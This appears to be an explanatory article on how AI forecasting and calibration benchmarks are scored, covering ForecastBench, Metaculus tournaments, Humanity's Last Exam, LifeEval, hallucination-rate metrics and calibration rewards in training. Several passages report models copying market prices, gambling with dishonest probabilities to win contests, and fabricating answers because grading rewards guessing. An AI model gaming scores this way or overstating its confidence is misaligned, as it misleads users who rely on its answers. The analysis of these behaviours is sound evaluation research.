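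Tournament organizers can annul a question instead of giving an arbitrary verdict. In its spring 2026 tournament for AI systems, the forecasting platform Metaculus scored 297 of 327 questions and left annulled questions out of its comparison with humans. But annulling questions may remove the cases in which events took a turn that the author hadn't imagined, and those could be some of the hardest to forecast.

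Topics often depend on where organizers can find questions. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of ForecastBench's early question bank, in which 3,353 of 6,402 questions were about security and defence. Nearly all of those came from one database of armed conflict and asked whether events such as riots would become more common in a given country. Of the 914 questions from Polymarket, 468 were about sport. KalshiBench, a benchmark from December 2025, took 300 questions from a single American exchange, Kalshi. All five models tested were overconfident, and only one scored better than someone who always stated the base rate of those 300 questions, which nobody could have known in advance. These results measure calibration on the subjects that Kalshi's customers bet on.

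Organizers also choose how far ahead to ask. ForecastBench's questions range from a week to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ones with known answers are mostly short-range. Organizers can get earlier results by using a stand-in for the outcome. In a 2025 presentation, the ForecastBench team said that it scored market questions against the crowd's current forecast until the questions resolved, then against the true outcome. Under that rule, a model that copies the crowd's probability of a human landing on Mars by 2030 can get a nearly perfect score for years.

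Tournaments also need a rule for missing forecasts. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, the benchmark requires models to answer at least 95% of the questions and treats a missing forecast as 50%. Metaculus lets bots skip questions but ranks them by total score, so a bot that skips a question gives up the chance to gain points. In spring 2026, two bots from the company Preseen both averaged about 18.3 points per question, but one finished second and the other fifth because the higher-ranked bot had answered about 290 questions and the other about 228. Ranking by average score would have placed them next to each other, but it would also have let a bot reach the top with a few lucky answers.

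### Scoring forecasters against one another

A raw score partly reflects how hard the questions were, as the earlier comparison of coin flips and rare events showed. When everyone answers the same questions, organizers can remove much of this effect by comparing forecasters with one another. On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus's peer score is

100 × (ln p − average of ln q)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the average runs over the probabilities q that everyone else gave to it. The version that Metaculus uses to rank bots counts only the forecast in place at one set moment.

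Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 40%, and it happens. Their peer scores are 49, 6 and −55, which add up to zero. If someone who said 90% replaces the one who said 40%, the same 80% forecast of the same event scores only 8.5 because the competition is stronger.

Peer scores don't give anyone a reason to lie about a probability. A forecaster can't change what the others say, so subtracting their average score leaves her best answer the same as under the log score. But a peer score of 20 means little to someone who doesn't know who else took part. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander argues that rankings of forecasters can be anchored only by including groups whose abilities we already roughly know, such as ordinary members of the public or CIA analysts.

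### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates. They ask, for example, whether a share price will be higher on a certain date than it is now, or whether a French weather station will record a warmer day. The other half are market questions, which come from four sites where people bet or make forecasts.

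Dataset questions and market questions each count for half of the overall score, even when far more of one kind have resolved. By August 2026, 521 of the superforecasters' dataset questions had resolved but only 57 of their market questions, so each resolved market question counted about nine times as much as a resolved dataset question.

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and newer AI systems have answered different ones, so a peer score won't work. ForecastBench instead estimates how hard each question was. For dataset questions it uses a statistical model in which

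Brier score = forecaster's effect + question's effect + error

The model links forecasters who have no questions in common through others who overlap with both. Here is a simplified example with made-up average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
| Older AI model | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Newer AI model | – | 0.15 |

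The older model scored 0.06 worse on the 2026 questions, so the method treats them as 0.06 harder. Subtracting 0.06 from the newer model's score of 0.15 gives an adjusted score of 0.09. This puts the newer model ahead of the superforecasters, even though it answered none of their questions.

This works if the later questions were harder, and by about the same amount for every forecaster. But the older model may have done worse only because its knowledge was out of date, in which case the newer model gets 0.06 of undue credit. ForecastBench reduces this risk by excluding models from its difficulty estimates more than a year after their training data ends.

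For market questions, the benchmark uses the market's error as the measure of difficulty. If the market price implies an 80% chance and the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% scores 0.01, so her adjusted score is −0.03, which means she beat the market. Someone who copies the market price gets an adjusted score of zero.

Some evidence supports the adjustment. Dominus reports that in the Institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. But simulated forecasters can differ from real ones in ways that matter here. On real data, Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.07 higher, so forecasters tend to look better relative to the market on questions where the market does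 worse. This made almost no difference to the superforecasters' score, because their mix of questions happened to balance out.

### The claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another to combine them. The Institute tested each leading entry against the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

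None of these values is low enough to reject equal accuracy by the usual standards. The forecasters may still differ in accuracy, because a small sample can hide a real difference and the humans' sample of market questions is small. The Institute says that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also warns that the superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024 and that its statistical extrapolation from those forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

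The Institute also reported that Cassi was the first AI system on the benchmark to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Early rankings on this leaderboard can change. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one of them still did in mid-April.

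Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published later in July, objects to the frozen baseline. The superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round, mostly alone and with little updating. The company says an average of about eight people forecast each question, under severe time pressure, whereas its own basic service uses at least 16, who work together and revise their forecasts as news arrives. It cites research from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

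This is a good reason to read the Institute's claim narrowly. The AI systems may match the median of individual superforecasters working quickly. That is an easier standard than matching a well-run team, but it may matter more to a government office that can't afford such a team. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells human forecasts to governments and companies.

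Good Judgment also objects that the questions don't represent what decision-makers need to know. The market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says these are really dataset questions, because sports and climate databases can settle them. Its clients tend to ask about unfamiliar political situations with little data, and often want more than a yes-or-no probability. The company would prefer a tournament in which public and private decision-makers nominate the questions.

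Such a tournament would be more useful to those decision-makers, but its questions wouldn't be neutral either. They would form a different reference class, quite possibly one that favours the kind of forecasting Good Judgment sells. ForecastBench's templates make it hard for anyone to pick questions that suit a favourite, but developers now know the templates and can prepare for them.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. By the company's account, the AI system did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters beat the market. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters kept their forecast at 100% while the market's was in the low 90s. This improved their Brier score by less than 0.01 relative to the market's, so we would need many such decisions to know whether their certainty was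 justified.

### Beating the market price

Models in ForecastBench's tournament can see a market price, usually about ten days old, for each market question. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 mostly repeated these prices. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of the 122 were identical to them. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't address whether today's leading systems do the same.

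The superforecasters could also see market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. Using a price is legitimate, since a good forecaster should pay attention to informed opinion, but someone can get a respectable score just by copying it. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving models the market data openly and measuring how much they improve on it.

In August 2026, Dominus used ForecastBench's published data to compare entries' accuracy with the market's. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate. Both counts are adjusted for the number of tests, because a few of the 527 entries would beat the market by luck alone.

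Dominus describes this as losing to the price the forecasters "were shown", but the calculation used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was about ten days newer than the one in the prompt and somewhat more accurate. The result is less lopsided than the headline when entries are compared with the price in the prompt, but 204 of 273 leaderboard entries (about three quarters) still did no better than copying that price.

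The following scores are for market questions, on ForecastBench's scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Market score, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Someone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Someone who copies the newer price | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

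Without the market price, the benchmark's own models did little better than the score of 50 they would have got by always answering 50%. They improved greatly when given the price, but would have done better still by submitting it unchanged as their forecast.

Cassi and the superforecasters do appear to add something. Tested individually, each beat the newer price by a margin that would usually count as significant, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two don't need a correction for 527 tests, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the Institute chose as its human baseline from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had already done well on much the same data.

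Since Dominus is pseudonymous, it matters how much of the analysis agrees with other sources. The count of 442 is Dominus's own, but the account of the scoring scale matches what the Institute has published. In March 2026, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

They first called this a strictly proper score, then corrected themselves after readers objected. On a single question, the score depends on |p − y|, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. Over hundreds of questions, the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears, and the rankings are the same as under the Brier score.

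The change of scale has a less obvious effect on comparisons over time. To calculate the index for market questions, ForecastBench takes a forecaster's average difference from the market and adds the market's own average Brier score across all questions. That average changes as more questions resolve. Here is what happened to the superforecasters:

| Date | Market's average Brier score | Superforecasters' difference | Brier Index |
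|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 0.056 | −0.0173 | 80.3 |
| August 2026 | 0.077 | −0.0173 | 75.6 |

The humans' index fell by 4.7 points in four months, though they had made no new forecasts since 2024 and their advantage over the market was the same. The newly resolved questions had been harder for the market, which lowered everyone's index. Anyone who compared the two dates without knowing this might conclude that the humans had got worse. The April figure matches the one Good Judgment quoted at the time, and the formula gives both scores.

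The Institute announced a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would give it a more recent human baseline. Good Judgment argues that the baseline from another one-off exercise would also go out of date, and would prefer a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts.

### People and bots on the same questions

Metaculus avoids much of the extrapolation problem in its FutureEval tournaments by having professional forecasters and AI systems answer some of the same questions in the same season. It hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots, using the median of each team's probabilities on yes-or-no questions.

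In the summer 2026 tournament, the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. The same comparison in earlier seasons gives the bots' improvement some context:

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
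| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These are peer scores between two teams, so on a yes-or-no question they depend on the ratio of the teams' probabilities. If the professionals gave 70% to something that happened, a gap of 20 points would mean that the bots had given it about 57%, and a gap of 0.26 would mean 69.8%.

The summer gap of 0.26 is far from statistically significant, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Together, these figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so the data would also fit a true lead of 5 points for either side. The p-value does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good. The figures do show that the bots have closed most of the gap with the professionals since mid-2025. In July, Good Judgment had cited these tournaments as evidence that professionals lead by a large margin, but neither 2026 season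 supports that.

The result also depends on which bots represent AI. When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots in the summer tournament, the bot team lost by 12.08 points per question. Among individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. Someone could use the same tournament to argue that AI has caught up, that the average bot is far behind, or that the best forecasters are still human.

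The type of question can also affect which side does better. In the spring tournament, the bots trailed by 2.5 points on 63 yes-or-no questions but led by 3.5 points on 21 questions that asked for a number. These samples are too small to show where bots are strongest, but the overall result would probably have been different if Metaculus had asked more numerical questions.

The human opponents matter as well. The Metaculus Cup is open to the public, and on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was leading it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks it is close. He works with Preseen, which makes forecasting bots, so he too has an interest in how people read these contests.

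All of FutureEval's questions resolve within a few months, so the tournament can't test whether a bot that matches professionals at predicting how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter would also match them at predicting the state of the car industry in ten years.

### Testing forecasters on the past

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved, a method called backtesting. They try to give the model only the information available before the event. Even if they succeed, selecting questions with known answers can change the base rate.

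Suppose someone writes 100 questions in 2026 about whether different events will happen by 2036. A forecaster gives each event a 40% chance, and 40 of them will happen, four in the first year. A researcher who collects the resolved questions after a year will find only those four, because a question can't resolve as no before 2036 unless its event becomes impossible. All four resolved as yes, so the forecaster looks 60 percentage points underconfident, although she was perfectly calibrated on the full set.

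A model can work out some answers from the fact that it is taking a backtest. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If the question appears in a 2025 test, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one 2024 dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another dataset was trivial for a similar reason. They propose including only questions for which every possible answer could have been checked by the test date. This removes the bias but leaves fewer questions, most of them short-range.

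Researchers can also write questions from old news reports, but news mostly covers things that happened. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think of asking that unless it had happened. When Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on four-option questions from the same dataset, it chose the right answer up to 80% of the time without seeing any news, compared with 25% for guessing. The model had apparently learned patterns in how the questions were written.

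Search engines can also leak information about the future. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020. They still got an article about the US Electoral College, probably because the attack on the Capitol in January 2021 had changed how the search engine ranked pages.

These problems have affected claims about AI forecasters. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced that its forecasting system was superhuman after testing it on 177 past Metaculus questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports a Brier score of 0.0934 for the system and 0.0952 for the human crowd. But the system's score included a statistical correction that nobody applied to the human forecasts. Without it, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. There were also signs that the system's searches could have returned information from after the forecast date, and an informal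 check on different questions didn't reproduce the result.

### When a gamble beats an honest forecast

A live tournament with a proper scoring rule can still reward dishonest probabilities if the prize goes to whoever comes first. Honest probabilities give the best expected score, but a forecaster who only wants to win may accept a lower expected score for a better chance of finishing first.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, every later flip in the contest has a 2/3 chance of heads. If it lands tails, every later flip has a 1/3 chance. Nobody sees the hidden coin, so an honest forecaster says 50% for every flip. Two gamblers each bet on one result of the hidden coin. These are their expected log scores per flip, where higher is better:

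| Forecast of heads on every flip | Hidden coin: heads | Hidden coin: tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but, with enough flips, almost never wins, because one of the gamblers is nearly certain to beat her. Checking calibration doesn't reveal that the winner gambled. If the hidden coin landed heads, about two thirds of the flips will be heads, so the gambler who said 2/3 will look perfectly calibrated and the honest forecaster will look about 17 points underconfident.

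Real questions often depend on a shared event in the same way. In September 2024, the answers to many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A forecaster could average over both outcomes or gamble by answering every question as if one candidate would win. Human contestants know about this kind of gamble, and the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said he had deliberately chosen his answers to maximize his chance of coming first. It is unclear whether AI systems gamble on purpose, but a developer who enters many versions and promotes the best one can get the same result without any version gambling deliberately.

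The risk that an entry will do well by luck grows with the number of entries. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster's warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." Metaculus guards against this by using one set of questions to choose its ten best bots and another to compare them with the professionals. A bot that was lucky on individual questions in the first set is unlikely to be equally lucky in the second. But both sets cover the same few months, so a bot that correctly gambled on an election or a war could benefit in both. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods so that no single event can decide every result.

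## Knowledge benchmarks and developers' rules about doubt

A knowledge benchmark uses questions whose answers somebody already knows, so its designers don't have to wait for events to reveal them. But they still choose which questions to keep and how heavily to penalize a wrong answer compared with "I don't know". Both choices help determine whether a model appears to express the right amount of doubt.

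### Keeping only the hard questions

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A designer who wants a harder test keeps only the 250 questions that an older model missed. The new model got 100 of those right.

| Questions | Number | Stated | Right | Stated minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 800 (80%) | 0 points |
| Older model missed | 250 | 80% | 100 (40%) | +40 points |
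| Older model got right | 750 | 80% | 700 (93%) | −13 points |

On the harder test, the new model looks 40 points overconfident, although its answers and confidence levels haven't changed. The designer never looked at the new model's results, but models tend to miss the same questions, so the older model's failure on a question is evidence that the question is hard. The new model didn't have that evidence. With a list of the questions the older model missed, it could have assigned 40% confidence to those and 93% to the rest.

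*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI used a filter of this kind to build the benchmark of the same name, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Nearly 1,000 experts competed for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions, which they first had to try on several leading models. The organizers rejected questions the models could answer, and accepted multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed the filter, and human reviewers chose the final set from those.

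The first models to take the finished exam got between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions right, with calibration errors of 73 to 89 points. The exam's measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% with an error of 89 points, so its stated confidence must have averaged roughly 80–90%. Phan and colleagues say the low accuracy is partly by design, but they don't excuse the calibration errors in the same way, because they think a model that does badly should recognize its uncertainty.

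This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about selection. A good forecaster should suspect that it is facing hard questions, and many of these questions look hard. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and most people would realize they don't know the answer.

The reply works only if a model can distinguish hard questions from easy ones. Suppose two models are perfectly calibrated on 1,000 questions, and we remove the questions each model gets right. The first model assigned 90% confidence to half of the questions and 20% to the other half. It is left with 50 questions from the first half and 400 from the second, and its average confidence on these is 28%. The second model assigned 80% to every question, so its average confidence is still 80%. Both models now have an accuracy of zero, but the first has a much smaller calibration error because it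 assigned lower confidence to harder questions.

GPT-4o's results look more like the second model's. The exam is therefore good evidence that early models failed to identify the expert questions they couldn't answer. It is much weaker evidence that they were overconfident about expert questions in general, because the filter had removed most of the ones they could answer. A model trained to give low confidence on anything resembling an exam question would score better here, but it might be underconfident when a bird anatomist asks it something similar at work.

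The filter also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and the models answer 80% of the others correctly. The filter keeps 190 of the other 950. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a correct answer doesn't match a wrong key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%, unless reviewers catch them.

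Reviewers evidently missed many flawed questions. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all of Humanity's Last Exam and could confirm only 668 questions as originally released. They corrected 1,143, though some corrections affected only the explanation, and left 689 as uncertain. On the text questions whose wording or answer they had changed, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 points to 28. Across all the text questions, its calibration error fell from 45 points to 36.

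Errors in the exam therefore accounted for a large part of the apparent overconfidence. The corrected results may overstate that part, because Zhai and colleagues used leading models' answers as evidence when they checked the key, although human experts made the final decisions. Even after the corrections, the seven models in their results had calibration errors of 32 to 63 points. Some answer keys are also open to reasonable dispute without being plainly wrong.

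### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. To control difficulty precisely, they designed a test called LifeEval. It gives a model a person's sex and the age the person has reached, then asks it to guess the age of death and give the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

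LifeEval doesn't select questions by whether any model got them right, and a model can see how hard each one is. Guessing a newborn's age of death to within a year is obviously harder than guessing an 80-year-old's to within 20 years. Yet the models adjusted too little:

| Margin allowed | Average confidence | Actual probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
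| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

The actual probability rose by 82 points between these two kinds of question, while the models' confidence rose by only 46. The usual explanation is regression to the mean, which can produce this pattern in people or machines without any vanity. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, so it will be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high.

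A test designer can therefore get almost any verdict on these models by choosing the mix of questions. A test with only one-year questions would show severe overconfidence, and one with only 20-year questions would show underconfidence. If 32% of the questions were one-year and 68% were 20-year, average confidence would match average accuracy almost exactly. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar effect of difficulty in 12 models, using a success estimate based on how much effort a task seemed to need. For every model, the estimate was higher relative to accuracy on the hard tasks than on the standard ones.

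LifeEval also shows that models can largely avoid this pattern. Five of the 11 models were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. For each 10-percentage-point increase in a question's difficulty, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 in the others. The increase was almost 10 points for Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 3, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. This supports the view that a good forecaster can adjust to hard questions, at least when the difficulty is obvious.

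The "actual probability" in LifeEval depends on a choice of reference class. Michael and colleagues calculated it separately for men and women from US government life tables based on 2022 death rates. A model whose estimates assumed that death rates would keep falling, or were based on another country's rates, would get a lower score even if its reasoning was sound. The tables are a sensible choice because they allow an exact comparison without waiting for outcomes. But the score measures calibration against a particular population's death rates, and the tables may be in some models' training data.

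Across the study's six question sets, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. These figures exclude 54 responses in which a model hedged with a phrase like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Michael and colleagues thought these responses were promising, but they hadn't planned a way to score them and didn't want to invent one afterwards.

### The price of a wrong answer

Most benchmarks give no credit for answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this encourages models to make things up. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing scores better on average even with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. They examined ten well-known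 benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth could give partial credit.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. A designer picks a confidence threshold t, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts

t / (1 − t)

for a wrong one. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right expects a score of

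p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Some human exams work this way, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine.

Suppose a cautious model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20. A bolder version gives the same answers but also guesses on those 20, and gets 10 right.

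| Threshold | Deduction for a wrong answer | Cautious: 60 right, 20 wrong | Bold: 70 right, 30 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 0 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | −120 | −200 |

The bold version scores higher than the other under ordinary grading but lower under any threshold above 50%. At a 90% threshold, both would have scored better by not answering, so neither is cautious enough for that test.

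Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty for a mistake would reflect the harm it does in real life, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. They propose instead that designers state the threshold t in the instructions, even if they choose it somewhat arbitrarily or at random. A model can then adjust to the stated threshold, and one model may be best at every threshold. If nobody states the threshold, a model has no indication of how cautious to be, and different levels of caution will score best on different benchmarks.

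Stating the threshold makes a test fairer and lets researchers check whether a model becomes more careful as the threshold rises. It helps less in ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be. Someone still has to decide how the model should behave when a patient asks about a dose and doesn't mention a threshold. The theory also shows only that ordinary grading rewards guessing. Experiments are needed to find out how much of real models' guessing comes from this incentive.

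Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest a different change. They would add a calibration column to leaderboards and have reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Readers could then decide for themselves how much errors matter. They note that the two proposals are compatible. The new column would still depend on the benchmark's questions, so hard questions would make most models look overconfident.

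### What a "hallucination rate" counts

The testing firm Artificial Analysis already penalizes wrong answers in its benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the firm tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

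A wrong answer therefore loses as many points as a right one gains, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50%. The instructions don't mention this threshold and state only that admitting to not knowing is better than answering wrongly. A model could reasonably follow them by answering only when it is 90% sure, but it would lose points.

A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth of the 36 models tested in 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. That would lower the threshold from 50% to 33%.

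The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is

wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. So the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and it can fall while the number of errors rises. Here are three imaginary models on 100 questions each:

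| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 25% | 40 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 50 | 37.5% | 60% | −10 |
| C | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 80 |

Model B has a lower hallucination rate than model A, despite making more errors and giving fewer right answers. Model C could be perfectly calibrated, with 90% confidence in every answer, and right to answer every question. It still has the worst possible hallucination rate, because it answered the questions it got wrong instead of declining them.

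The firm's 2025 results include a real case of this. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. By these figures, GPT-5 answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly and Haiku about 22%. But among the answers that were clearly right or wrong, 56% of GPT-5's and 58% of Haiku's were wrong, so someone who received an answer from either model had about the same reason to doubt it.

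The rate measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, which is useful to a company that wants its chatbot to pass difficult questions to a human or a search engine. But each model's rate comes from a different set of questions, the ones it failed. The questions a strong model fails may be unusually deceptive, so the strong model may have had better grounds for confidence than a weak model that failed easier ones.

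Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in late October 2026, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November. The second figure doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers were wrong, but the gap is large enough to suggest a difference in total errors. Argon can't have answered more than about 4% of all the questions wrongly. With a rate of 59%, Astra would have needed an accuracy above 93% to make so few errors. The rates alone don't show which model gave more right answers, and a user might accept some extra errors to get more right answers.

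### Developers' written standards

AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does.

Anthropic's standard requires the model to report its own assessment of the evidence, whatever the user plans to do with it. Under OpenAI's standard, the model should mention doubt that could affect the user's decision, so it has to work out what that decision is. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer. Someone doing a pub quiz would write it down either way, so the model has little need to mention its doubt. A nurse asking about a dose would look it up if she knew there was a 10% chance of error, so the model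 should tell her.

OpenAI's approach fits the idea that people have different thresholds for acting. But it also gives the model more ways to be wrong, because it can be right about the medicine and wrong about who is asking. Anthropic's approach avoids that problem but offers less help in deciding which of many small doubts to include in a short answer.

### Rewarding calibrated answers in training

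Developers can also build a standard for doubt into training. The usual way to train a reasoning model is to let it attempt many problems and reward it when its final answer is right. As with ordinary benchmarks, a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge does. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence p with each answer, and changed the reward to

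y − (p − y)²

which is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier score. As the earlier discussion of scoring rules showed, a model does best under this reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its honest confidence.

Kalai and colleagues' thresholds lead to the same reward. If we multiply all the points in their scheme by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Consider a model that answers whenever p is above t. If we add up its points over every threshold from 0 to 1, with the same weight of 2 as for the crowd with umbrellas, the total is 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues used exactly these rewards, so their method treats every threshold as equally common, which may or may not suit the people who use the model.

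The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set in which each question needs facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they gave the model eight paragraphs per question and varied how many of the two useful ones were included. A third of the questions came with both, a third with one and a third with neither. The model learned to write its reasoning, its answer, a short analysis of what might be wrong and then its confidence. For comparison, they trained another copy, rewarding it only for right answers.

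| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the new reward reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model trained only for correctness had an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, so it must have stated a confidence close to 100% for practically every answer. This experiment supports the argument that right-or-wrong grading produces models that don't express doubt. The comparison is slightly unfair, however, because that model had not been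 trained to state a confidence. The researchers got one by adding a request for a number to the end of its answer.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis of possible errors. The calibrated model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis. Asking the other model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

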